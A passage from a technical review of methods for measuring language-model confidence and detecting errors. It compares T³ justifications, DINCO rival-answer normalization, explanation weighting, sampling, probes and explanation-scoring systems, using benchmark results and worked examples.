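The comparison with ordinary reasoning is the most important test of whether arguing for rejected answers helps. The final prompt held as many explanations as before, but the model had written each one by reasoning from the question to whatever answer it reached. The AUROC fell on every dataset, on SNLI from 0.779 to 0.671. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, though it plausibly could have, since meaningless filler can improve a model's answers.

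It is unclear which difference between the two sets of explanations was responsible. Several samples of a model's ordinary reasoning will often support the same answer, so the final prompt may contain arguments for only that answer. On IMDB, the score was lower with these explanations than with none (0.724 against 0.828). The per-option justifications may help because they contain evidence for the right answer, or because they keep the model from reasoning only in favor of its first choice. None of the tested versions used filler text of equal length as a control.

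Seeing the arguments side by side was important for the two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. When the model saw one justification at a time, its score on SNLI fell to 0.685 and on HANS to 0.541, close to guessing. Scores on the other four datasets hardly changed, and the one on PIQA rose slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the options in commonsense questions are more independent and objective, so the model can assess each one without the others. The labels in SNLI are harder to judge separately. For example, "neutral" means the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true, and an argument for it can look sound until one reads the argument for "contradiction".

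The order of the justifications had a large effect. When the model read them in only one order, its score fell from 0.879 to 0.759 on IMDB and from 0.813 to 0.717 on Flipkart. Both are below the scores with no justifications, so on the review datasets a single reading made the model worse at detecting its errors. Adding a second reading in reverse order raised the scores above those with no justifications, as one would expect if the model often favours the first argument, as it did with the shirt and the sponge. The second reading takes little extra compute, but the need for it shows that GPT-3.5 judged the arguments poorly, quite apart from any bias towards fluent text.

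The wording of the instruction to justify an option also mattered. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase it three times and averaged the results. The mean was 0.627 on HANS and 0.780 on Flipkart, compared with 0.699 and 0.813 for the original wording. On Flipkart, this was slightly worse than the bare request. On PIQA the mean was 0.842, a little above the original. Rephrasing the final prompt made much less difference, so the instability apparently comes from the arguments. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to set a threshold once and keep it.

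Another of their checks is relevant to models that reason before they answer. Instead of GPT-3.5's single answer, they scored the answer that won a majority vote. On CommonsenseQA, T³ had an AUROC of 0.827 when the votes came from direct answers, but only 0.750 when they came from step-by-step reasoning, barely above sampled reasoning at 0.743. This drop fits the expectation that reasoning removes slips and leaves errors that are harder to detect. But the support is thin, because the AUROC fell on only one of the three datasets. It stayed near 0.69 on HANS and rose from 0.822 to 0.843 on Flipkart.

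### Other models and an independent re-run

The results on the Flipkart reviews varied between models. GLM-4 scored higher with T³ (0.833) than with the bare request (0.811). Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4, but the justifications barely improved its score, from 0.808 to 0.810.

Gemini 1.0 often failed at the first step. When told to justify a particular option, it tended to pick its own answer and explain that instead. The final prompt might then contain several arguments for the same option under different labels, and none for the rejected answer. T³ alone scored below the best competing method on all three datasets that Li and colleagues tried with Gemini, by 0.030 on Flipkart and 0.039 on both PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Combining it with the prompt ensemble gave the best score on PIQA (0.905) and on CommonsenseQA (0.775, just above the ensemble's 0.773). Anyone who repeats the experiment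 should check that each justification defends its assigned option.

For the only independent re-run, Becker and Soatto (2024, *Cycles of Thought*) built their own version of T³ from the published description and prompts. They used the same release of GPT-3.5 on up to 250 questions per dataset. Besides CommonsenseQA, they included TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and two subjects from the exam collection MMLU.

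| Dataset | Probabilities only | T³, re-run | Sampled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.612 | 0.706 | 0.805 |
| MedQA | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.781 |
| MMLU professional law | 0.585 | 0.657 | 0.751 |
| MMLU conceptual physics | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.789 |

These results are much weaker than the originals. The CommonsenseQA score was 0.688, compared with 0.835 in the original, though Becker and Soatto describe their figures as slightly below the published ones and attribute this to different test questions. That explanation is doubtful, because the bare request scored almost the same in both papers (0.690 and 0.694). Forgetting to reverse the order of the justifications wouldn't explain the gap either, since Li and colleagues' single-order version scored 0.803.

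The justifications helped on three of the five datasets, by 0.07 to 0.09, but sampled reasoning did better on all five, with only five samples per question. The MedQA result is the most discouraging for using the method where errors can do serious harm. GPT-3.5 got about 59% of those questions right, and after it had argued for every option, its confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

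### Weighting explanations by whether they fit the question

Becker and Soatto's own method uses explanations differently. They start from the intuition that people are confident in an answer when there are plausible explanations for it and none for the alternatives. The model writes N explanations for a question, five in the main tests. For each explanation eₙ, it then answers a true-or-false question: given the original question as a premise, is this explanation correct? The probability of "true" is the explanation's weight, ρₙ. Finally, the model reads the question with that explanation and assigns a probability to every option. The confidence in an answer *a* is the weighted average:

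confidence(a) = Σₙ (ρₙ / Σₘ ρₘ) · p(a | question, eₙ)

Suppose the model writes three explanations for the question about the third president. Their weights are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the probabilities of Monroe after each are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. A plain average gives Monroe 0.50. The weighted average is lower, (0.18 + 0.09 + 0.45) / 2.0 = 0.36, because the explanation that most favours Monroe has little weight.

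Becker and Soatto's entailment probability, ρ, measures whether the explanation follows from the question, not whether the answer follows from the explanation. A model can make almost any answer follow from an explanation by choosing suitable premises. It is harder to make the explanation follow from the question this way, but ρ relies only on the model's own assessment of whether it does.

The main method samples explanations from the question alone instead of asking the model to justify each option, so a rejected answer is justified only if a sampled explanation happens to support it. If all five explanations support Monroe, the model gives no justification for Jefferson. The method is therefore closer to sampled reasoning, with explanations as weights, than to T³.

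A preliminary experiment in the same paper does use assigned answers. Becker and Soatto gave GPT-3.5 questions from TruthfulQA, each with an answer they knew to be right or wrong, and asked it to explain why that answer could be correct. They then compared the two sets of explanations on two scores, one of which was likelihood, the average log-probability that the model assigned to each successive piece of the text. The explanations of right answers were slightly more likely on average, but the two distributions overlapped so heavily that the score was of little use.

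The other score was the entailment probability. The explanations of wrong answers had a distinct tail of low values, so a very low score suggests that the explanation is for a wrong answer, while an ordinary score is much weaker evidence. A check for errors could reject any chosen answer whose justification scores very low, but it would miss wrong answers whose justifications score normally. The experiment pooled explanations from many questions, so it doesn't show how often the right answer's explanation scored higher than the wrong one's on the same question, which is the comparison the strength gap relies on.

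The separation also depended on what they asked. When they replaced the entailment question with "Is this the most likely explanation?", or asked whether the explanation completely described the question, the scores for right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart. They tried these alternatives on MMLU questions, so the change of dataset may partly explain the result.

With GPT-4 Turbo, the full method's average AUROC over the five datasets was 0.859, compared with 0.801 for the best baseline, sampled reasoning. The largest improvements were on CommonsenseQA (0.875 against 0.755 for the best baseline) and TruthfulQA (0.948 against 0.849). With GPT-3.5 the average advantage was small, 0.802 against 0.789 for the better of two versions, and a baseline scored higher on CommonsenseQA and conceptual physics. Becker and Soatto tested GPT-4 Turbo on only 100 questions per dataset. The model got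 92% of the physics questions right, so that comparison includes about eight errors.

Judging the explanations probably accounts for little of this benefit. On GPT-3.5, Becker and Soatto also tested a version that gave every explanation equal weight, and its average AUROC was 0.805, against 0.811 for the full method. Most of the benefit came from reading the probabilities of all the options after each explanation. Sampled reasoning only counts final answers, so with five samples its confidence can take just six values and many answers tie, while an average of probabilities can take many more values. Weighting the explanations helped somewhat more on MedQA (0.798 against 0.778) and law (0.792 against 0.774), and made no real difference elsewhere.

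When Becker and Soatto reversed the instruction so that the model answered before explaining, the AUROC fell on all five datasets, by 0.014 to 0.055, with the largest drop on MedQA. The explanations written after the answer were rationalizations, like every justification in T³, and they carried less information about whether the answer was right. T³ can still work, because it compares rationalizations for different answers, but it starts with less informative text.

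Becker and Soatto also suggest an extension that would check whether each option is stable, meaning that the model arrives at that answer after reading an explanation it wrote for it. They offer this as a way to interpret their method and didn't test it.

### Relatives of the method on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the T³ tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but the problem T³ was designed for persists. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 percentage points more confident in an answer to an MMLU question when the prompt presented it as the model's own. T³ may avoid some of this bias, because its final prompt presents the arguments as possible explanations and doesn't tell the model which option it chose.

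The most closely related later evidence comes from models that reason at length before answering and often consider alternatives unprompted. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six such models with versions that don't reason this way. They then had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of one of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only what supported the final answer. They gave the model the edited reasoning and had it rate its confidence again.

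When the model did not consider alternative answers, its calibration error on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options, rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. On a second set of open questions, the calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.341, but the AUROC fell only from 0.749 to 0.728. Keeping the alternatives but removing the model's explicit reflection on its own confidence lowered the AUROC on that second set further, to 0.718. So considering other answers helps, mainly by reducing overconfidence. Yoon and colleagues also found that making a model think longer by adding "Wait," at the end of its reasoning did not reliably help. However, these models could dismiss an alternative in half a sentence and were never required to argue for it.

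Research on coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps, has produced broadly similar results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated whether a finished piece of code would succeed, after either an ordinary review or an instruction to look for bugs. Looking for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but stayed at about 0.55 for GPT. The cost per task more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52. An agent that looks for bugs argues against its answer without arguing for a rival, so this method is related to the strength gap but not the same.

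The re-run of T³ shows the same pattern. Its average calibration error over the five datasets was about 0.13, lower than for the four baselines and Becker and Soatto's own method, but its AUROC was well below that of sampled reasoning. Justifying every option makes a model less confident. If confidence falls for right and wrong answers alike, the model's stated confidence moves closer to its accuracy without getting much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

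### What a list of options gives away

Nearly all of these tests of justifications use multiple-choice questions, as do many recent tests of confidence. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for instance, the model scores each listed option separately and never writes its own answer. We can learn little from such tests about open-ended questions.

A list of options can reveal an error before anyone asks for a justification. A model that calculates 42 would give that answer to an open question, but if the options are 36, 40, 48 and 54, the absence of 42 is good evidence that its calculation is wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that models that don't reason at length tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was on the list. When it wasn't, they tended to pick the closest option and state 85%. This difference in confidence was enough to raise the AUROC, and on two sets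 of mathematics questions one such model, GLM-4-0414, scored higher than its reasoning counterpart.

A short list of options also makes it easy to turn criticism of one answer into support for another. Four of Li and colleagues' six datasets have only two options, so any good reason against one is a reason for the other. With an open question, ruling out one answer can leave countless others possible. Four of the datasets, not all the same ones, also include all the evidence in the prompt, either a review or a pair of sentences. The model can check an argument about a film review against the review, but it has no such text for checking an invented date in an argument about a president.

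Open-ended questions also require a source of rival answers. Li and colleagues tested the method on an open-ended version of TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 answered each question, GLM-4 supplied one alternative, and GPT-3.5 then justified both. GPT-4 graded the answers. T³ reached an AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.618 for the bare request and 0.630 for the hybrid method. Combining T³ with the bare request gave the best score, 0.644, which is still weak. The justifications added almost nothing here, but TruthfulQA is a hard case for them because its questions are built around popular misconceptions. When GPT-3.5 and GLM-4 share the misconception, both candidate answers are wrong, and neither justification supports the true answer.

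## Confidence in rival answers compared with repeated sampling

T³ makes a model write an argument for every option but scores only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Skipping the arguments and asking how confident the model is in each rival answer takes less compute. If the model rates several incompatible answers about as likely to be correct as its own, there is reason to doubt its choice.

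*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea called DINCO, short for "distractor-normalized coherence", where a distractor is a rival answer. Unlike T³, DINCO was designed for open questions, so it has to find the rival answers itself.

### From separate confidences to one score

DINCO has five steps:

1. The model answers the question. A *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, then finds other answers the model might have given.
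2. The model judges each answer in a separate prompt that mentions none of the others. Its confidence is P(True), or a stated percentage if the provider hides probabilities.
3. A small second model, trained to recognise entailment and contradiction, gives each rival two weights between 0 and 1. One weight corrects for duplicates, so two rivals with the same meaning count about half each. The other is the probability that the rival really contradicts the chosen answer.
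4. A program multiplies each rival's confidence by its two weights, adds the results to the confidence in the chosen answer, and divides the chosen answer's confidence by this total.
5. The final score is the average of that result and the answer's self-consistency.

With c₀ for the confidence in the chosen answer, cᵢ for the confidence in rival i, and uᵢ and dᵢ for its two weights:

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ·uᵢ·dᵢ)

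DINCO = ½ · normalized confidence + ½ · self-consistency

Suppose a model is asked who the third president was and gives Monroe a confidence of 0.9, Jefferson 0.8 and Adams 0.7. Only one of them can be correct, so both rivals to Monroe have full weight. The total is 2.4, and Monroe's normalized confidence is 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If Jefferson and Adams had received 0.05 each, the total would be 1 and Monroe's confidence would stay at 0.9. Averaging each result with a self-consistency of 0.6 gives final scores of about 0.49 and 0.75. The total can't fall below 1, because otherwise a confidence of 0.3 in Monroe and zero in both rivals would be normalized to 1.

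The strength gap depends only on the best rival, while DINCO normalizes using the summed confidence of all rivals. If the chosen answer has a confidence of 0.9 and ten rivals have 0.3 each, the gap is 0.6, but the chosen answer's normalized confidence is only 0.23.

In one published example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. It answered "a gun", with a confidence of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to "a bomb" and "a jar of pickled gherkins", and 0.99 to "a jar of pickles". After weighting, the two jars counted as roughly one rival, and "a secret weapon" counted for almost nothing because a gun could be one. The weighted total was 5.91, which gave a normalized confidence of 0.17. The answer key lists "a machine gun", so "a gun" is arguably right. The low score reflects how little information the model had about the cello case,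 and a lucky guess would have received the same score.

### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute such totals to *suggestibility*, meaning that when a model knows little about a subject, reading a claim makes it more inclined to accept it. For example, a model that has never heard of the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also to the claim that he was born in 1990. They treat stated confidence as an underlying confidence multiplied by an inflation factor, and assume that the factor is about the same for all rival answers to a question. Because the underlying confidences in a complete set of mutually exclusive answers must add up to 1, the total of the stated confidences estimates the factor, and dividing each stated confidence by that total removes the inflation.

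In a test of this, Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total confidence had a higher mean and median on the questions the model got wrong, but many right answers had totals above 1, and some wrong ones had totals near zero. GPT-4.1's totals also tended to be higher for wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models.

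The assumption that a model inflates its confidence in all answers equally may be wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B check its own TriviaQA answers. It confirmed 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. Its bias towards "yes" was weaker when it checked answers it had not produced. If a model inflates its confidence in its own answer more than in the rivals, dividing by the total removes only part of the inflation.

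Wang and Stengel-Eskin also compared the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to produce with the answer it was most likely to accept. These matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Producing and judging therefore give partly different information, which is why DINCO averages a score from each.

### Gains over sampling

The table gives AUROC for P(True) alone, self-consistency with ten samples, the normalized confidence, and DINCO with five samples and five rivals. FactScore splits a generated biography into individual claims and checks each against Wikipedia.

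| Dataset and model | P(True) | Self-consistency | Normalized | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 0.862 | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
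| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |
| FactScore, Qwen3-8B | 0.625 | 0.771 | 0.681 | 0.767 |
| FactScore, Gemma-3-4B | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.793 |

Accounting for rival answers improves on P(True) in every row. DINCO beats sampling by an average of 0.086 on TriviaQA but only 0.025 on SimpleQA, and the two are level on the biographies. The gains in calibration are steadier. DINCO lowers calibration error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA (leaving out Qwen3-32B), 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on FactScore, compared with the best other method.

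On SimpleQA, the probability that the model assigned to its answer while generating it separated right from wrong answers at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini. This signal is even simpler and takes no extra calls. It works best when an answer has one standard wording, and on TriviaQA it did worse than DINCO.

On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, self-consistency improved very little between 10 and 100 samples and still did worse than DINCO while using 7.6 times as much compute. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but that can't help if the model often produces a wrong one.

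The method depends on access to probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only text from GPT-4.1 and Gemini, DINCO's AUROC fell to 0.605 and 0.697, well below that of repeated sampling. In one example, GPT-4.1 answered with 100% confidence that a certain mufti of Tunisia had served for 2 years, when the correct answer is 3. It was also 100% confident in seven of nine other numbers, and 80% confident in the remaining two. When a model gives nearly every answer high confidence, the total shows that its answer is unreliable, but many questions get almost the same score.

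Weighting for duplicates and contradiction and using separate prompts both helped. Without the weights, the normalized confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.853 to 0.778 for Qwen3-8B, which is worse than not dividing at all. When the same model listed ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply, instead of answering separate prompts, its AUROC was 0.604. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model can make such a list add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO relies on. T³ also shows the model all the options at once, so it may lose some of this signal.

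### Tests by other researchers

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) tested DINCO on four small models with 2,000 questions from four datasets. It also tested a simpler version that compares P(True) across the answers, without weights or sampling.

| Model | Stated confidence | Rivals only | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.762 |
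| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.566 |

DINCO did well on three models but failed on Gemma 2-2B, where its calibration error was 0.408, compared with 0.256 for stated confidence. The DINCO column is not strictly comparable with the others because its beam search picked different answers, with different errors, and fewer of them were right (46.6% against 57.6% for Llama 3.2-3B). The simpler version improved AUROC on all four models but made calibration slightly worse on a fifth, Qwen 2.5-3B.

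Comparing rival answers makes sense only if at most one of them is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) showed models a list of candidate answers, without arguments, before asking how confident they were in their own. On the data with the fewest questions that had several correct answers, the list raised the AUROC from about 0.67 to 0.75 in one case and 0.74 in another, and made almost no difference in a third. As the share of such questions grew, all of these scores fell, and in the third case the list began to make the AUROC worse. A model asked to name a French city should be confident in both Lyon and Paris. DINCO's contradiction weight is meant to handle such questions, but justifications would face the same difficulty, since there is a good argument for each city.

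### Errors that repeat

Self-consistency assumes that a model will give different answers on different tries when it doesn't know the right one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that break this assumption. It calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

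Simple agreement can't detect these errors. Each has an agreement of 1, so a right answer can tie with it but never score higher. If 70% of right answers also have full agreement, the AUROC is 0.35, because each tie counts as half.

Tan and colleagues tested several methods on each kind of error. The figures below are averages over four models and two datasets. *Semantic entropy* is a form of self-consistency that groups samples by meaning. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The researchers tested each probe on a different dataset from the one they used to train it.

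| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The share of errors that repeat across samples depends on which errors are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the false answers from a Llama 3 model on one reading dataset were identical in all ten samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at errors made with high confidence and found that over 68% persisted across ten samples.

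Tan and colleagues did not test rival answers on self-consistent errors. Rival answers might still help there, because P(True) keeps part of its signal on these errors and a beam search can find rivals that never appear in random samples. *The Alignment Paradox* reports similar evidence. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, self-consistency was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The spread of the remaining probability over other words, a crude measure of the model's confidence in alternatives, did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

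But whether confidence in rival answers reveals a repeated error depends largely on why the error repeats. If the model learned little about the subject and always gives the same guess, it may well assign high confidence to the rivals too, and the total will reveal the error. If it learned a misconception, it will assign the rivals low confidence and the error will go undetected. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, and links this to the popular myths that the dataset collects. Half of the DINCO score also comes from self-consistency, so a self-consistent error always scores at least 0.5, and a user who flags only scores below 0.5 would never catch it.

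A second model helps more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, which is a good reason to have a model from another family judge the rival answers or the justifications for them.

### What reasoning does to agreement

Models that reason before they answer make fewer errors, but their wrong answers to the same problem are more often identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For example, if four of a model's six wrong answers are "12" and the other two differ from 12 and from each other, 6 of the 15 pairs match, so the measure is 0.4.

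Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five datasets. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 0.609 to 0.744 on four-option science questions. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but repeated sampling is worse at detecting them.

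Althoubi also tested whether weighting votes by confidence could improve on a plain majority vote. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no weighted vote was significantly better. Weighting rarely changed the winner, and when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time. This is discouraging for using confidence to replace answers as well as to flag them. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on, so a threshold chosen in one mode may be useless in the other.

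### Whose judgement the internal signals follow

Reading a model's activations does not necessarily avoid the problems of asking it whether its answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations just after it had written an answer. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.986 whether Gemma would later call that answer correct, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of outward signals. But Gemma called most of its wrong answers correct, so predicting its judgment does not reliably identify errors. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted only modestly well whether the new one would be right (0.614).

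Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, distinguished a model's verdict on its own answer from whether the answer was correct. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions several times, then judged their own answers. Lu focused on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that measures truth should score the rejected right answers higher. Simple probes fitted only to correctness on one subject and tested on the other instead ranked the endorsed wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of pairs.

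These cases suggest that a probe can reproduce the model's misconceptions. Justifications have an advantage here because they contain claims that someone else can check. But these are selected cases in which the model was confident in its verdict, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that probes are of some use on ordinary answers.

### The cost of each method

The table compares the work needed to check a short answer when there are five candidates, including the chosen one.

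| Method | Calls after the first answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1 | One word |
| Rivals only | 5 | Five one-word verdicts, plus the rivals if the question has no options |
| T³ | 7 | Five justifications and two sets of probabilities |
| Self-consistency | 10 | Ten answers |
| DINCO | About 10 | Five answers, five rivals and a verdict on each candidate |

The row for DINCO follows Wang and Stengel-Eskin's standard setting, with five rivals and with finding and judging a rival counted as one call. They found that DINCO used 32% more compute than ten samples on TriviaQA.

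Counting calls understates how much computation T³ needs, because a justification is much longer than a one-word verdict. If each of the five justifications takes 150 word-pieces, the model writes 750 in total and then reads them all twice. But if the model reasons before answering and uses 5,000 word-pieces of reasoning per answer, ten samples would take 50,000, far more than the justifications.

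For multiple-choice questions, a single pass through the model can give its confidence in every rival answer. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divided the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. On CommonsenseQA, this gave five open models AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.847. T³ reached 0.835 on the same dataset with seven calls to GPT-3.5, though the models and question samples differ. For open questions, Xie, Liu and Yao used a form of P(True). One model's average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.806 to 0.879 after further training on examples, while it was 0.809 after reinforcement learning.

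Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not include T³ among their baselines, so their results don't show whether arguments add anything when the model judges each rival separately. Li and colleagues found that justifications helped, but their model saw all the options in one prompt. A direct test would take one set of rivals and record the model's confidence in each, first with no added text, then after an argument for that rival, and then after filler of the same length.

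## Choosing the answer with the best-scoring explanation

Several systems write an explanation supporting each candidate answer, score each explanation by stated rules and choose the answer whose explanation scores highest. Anyone who doubts the result can look up which premise or feature of the text decided it, which a confidence score alone would not show.

### Scoring an explanation by its features

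Logical validity alone barely beat guessing in the tests by Dalal and colleagues, but their full system, IBE-Eval, measures other features too. One of their questions asks why a balloon expanded, with the options "I blew into it" and "I pricked it". The model writes a chain of if-then steps from each option to the expanded balloon, with the assumption behind each step. IBE-Eval then measures four things:

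- *Consistency*: whether a logic program can derive the outcome from the option using those steps.
- *Parsimony*: how many steps the derivation takes, and how many nouns the explanation adds to those in the option and the outcome.
- *Coherence*: how strongly each "if" part entails its "then" part, on average, according to a small model trained to recognise entailment.
- *Hedging*: how uncertain the wording is, according to a small model trained on scientific statements that people had rated for certainty. Words like "may" and "probably" raise this score.

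The explanation for "I blew into it" needs only two steps: blowing inflates the balloon, and an inflated balloon expands. A linear regression, fitted to training questions with known answers, combines the measurements into one score per explanation. The table shows how often each method picked the right option on two sets of cause-and-effect questions. The judge in the last column is GPT-3.5, which read both explanations and chose the more plausible one.

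| Questions and model | Hedging alone | Best other feature alone | All features | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, GPT-3.5 | 70% | 67% (steps or new nouns) | 77% | 59% |
| COPA, Llama 2 13B | 65% | 66% (coherence) | 74% | 47% |
| COPA, Llama 2 7B | 61% | 63% (steps) | 70% | 63% |
| E-CARE, GPT-3.5 | 59% | 66% (steps or new nouns) | 74% | 43% |
| E-CARE, Llama 2 13B | 56% | 57% (new nouns or coherence) | 70% | 61% |
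| E-CARE, Llama 2 7B | 60% | 59% (coherence) | 73% | 52% |

In a regression, hedging was the strongest predictor of the right answer and was statistically significant for all three models. The models hedged more when they explained the wrong option. On its own, though, hedging was the best feature in only two of the six rows. Explanations for wrong options also had about 6% more steps and 10% more new nouns. The features work much better together, averaging 73% compared with 62% for hedging alone and 54% for the judge.

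It is unclear how much this would help detect errors. The prompt told the model to explain both options and then say which was more plausible, so the hedging may only show which option the model already favoured. Dalal and colleagues don't report how often the models' own choices were right, so we can't tell whether the features add anything to those choices. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 two-option questions right, and IBE-Eval picks the right option 77% of the time whether or not the model did. Flagging every answer where the two disagree would catch about 8 of the 10 errors, but it would also flag about 21 right answers. If the explanations repeat the model's mistakes, it would catch fewer errors.

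Hedging also depends on style. A developer could train a model to write confidently, or a user could tell it to avoid "may" and "could", and hedging would become a weaker signal even though the facts had not changed. Parsimony and coherence are harder to fake, but they are part of what Lipton calls loveliness, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training pushes models towards lovely explanations over likely ones. IBE-Eval does not check whether the premises are true.

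### Checking the reasons with further reasons

A system can also question the reasons themselves. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, did this for true-or-false claims, with a method named after Socrates's habit of questioning people until their contradictions came out. It has five steps:

1. The model completes "True, because" and "False, because" for the claim, three times each.
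2. The model judges each reason and also its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, the reason is settled. Otherwise the model writes an argument for that reason and one against it.
3. A program removes any branch that doesn't end in a settled statement.
4. Each settled statement at the end of a branch gets a *belief weight*, and each link between a reason and the statement above it gets a *link weight*.
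5. A solver labels every statement true or false so that the total weight of the satisfied constraints is as high as possible. Computer scientists call this problem weighted MAX-SAT.

For a reason E that the model accepts, written to defend answer A to a claim Q, the weights are:

belief weight = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

link weight = p(E | Q, A) / (p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, opposite of A))

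The link weight is high if the model is much more likely to write E when defending A than when defending the opposite answer.

One of Jung and colleagues' examples is the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. Their model's reason against it was that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to that reason being true and 0.1 to its negation being true. The belief weight is then (0.9 − 0.1)/1.0 = 0.8. In the rest of the tree, which is invented, the model gives two reasons for the claim, that Kirk commands a starship and that Kirk fought Darth Vader. The starship reason has a belief weight of 0.9. But the model labels both the Vader reason and its negation true, so it goes a level deeper and writes that Vader's enemies were the Jedi, which has a belief weight of 0.6.

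| Constraint | Weight | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk is a *Star Trek* character | 0.8 | Met | Broken |
| If he is, the claim is false | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Kirk commands a starship | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| If he does, the claim is true | 0.6 | Broken | Met |
| If Kirk fought Vader, the claim is true | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Vader's enemies were the Jedi | 0.6 | Met | Met |
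| If they were, Kirk did not fight Vader | 0.8 | Met | Met |
| Total weight met | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

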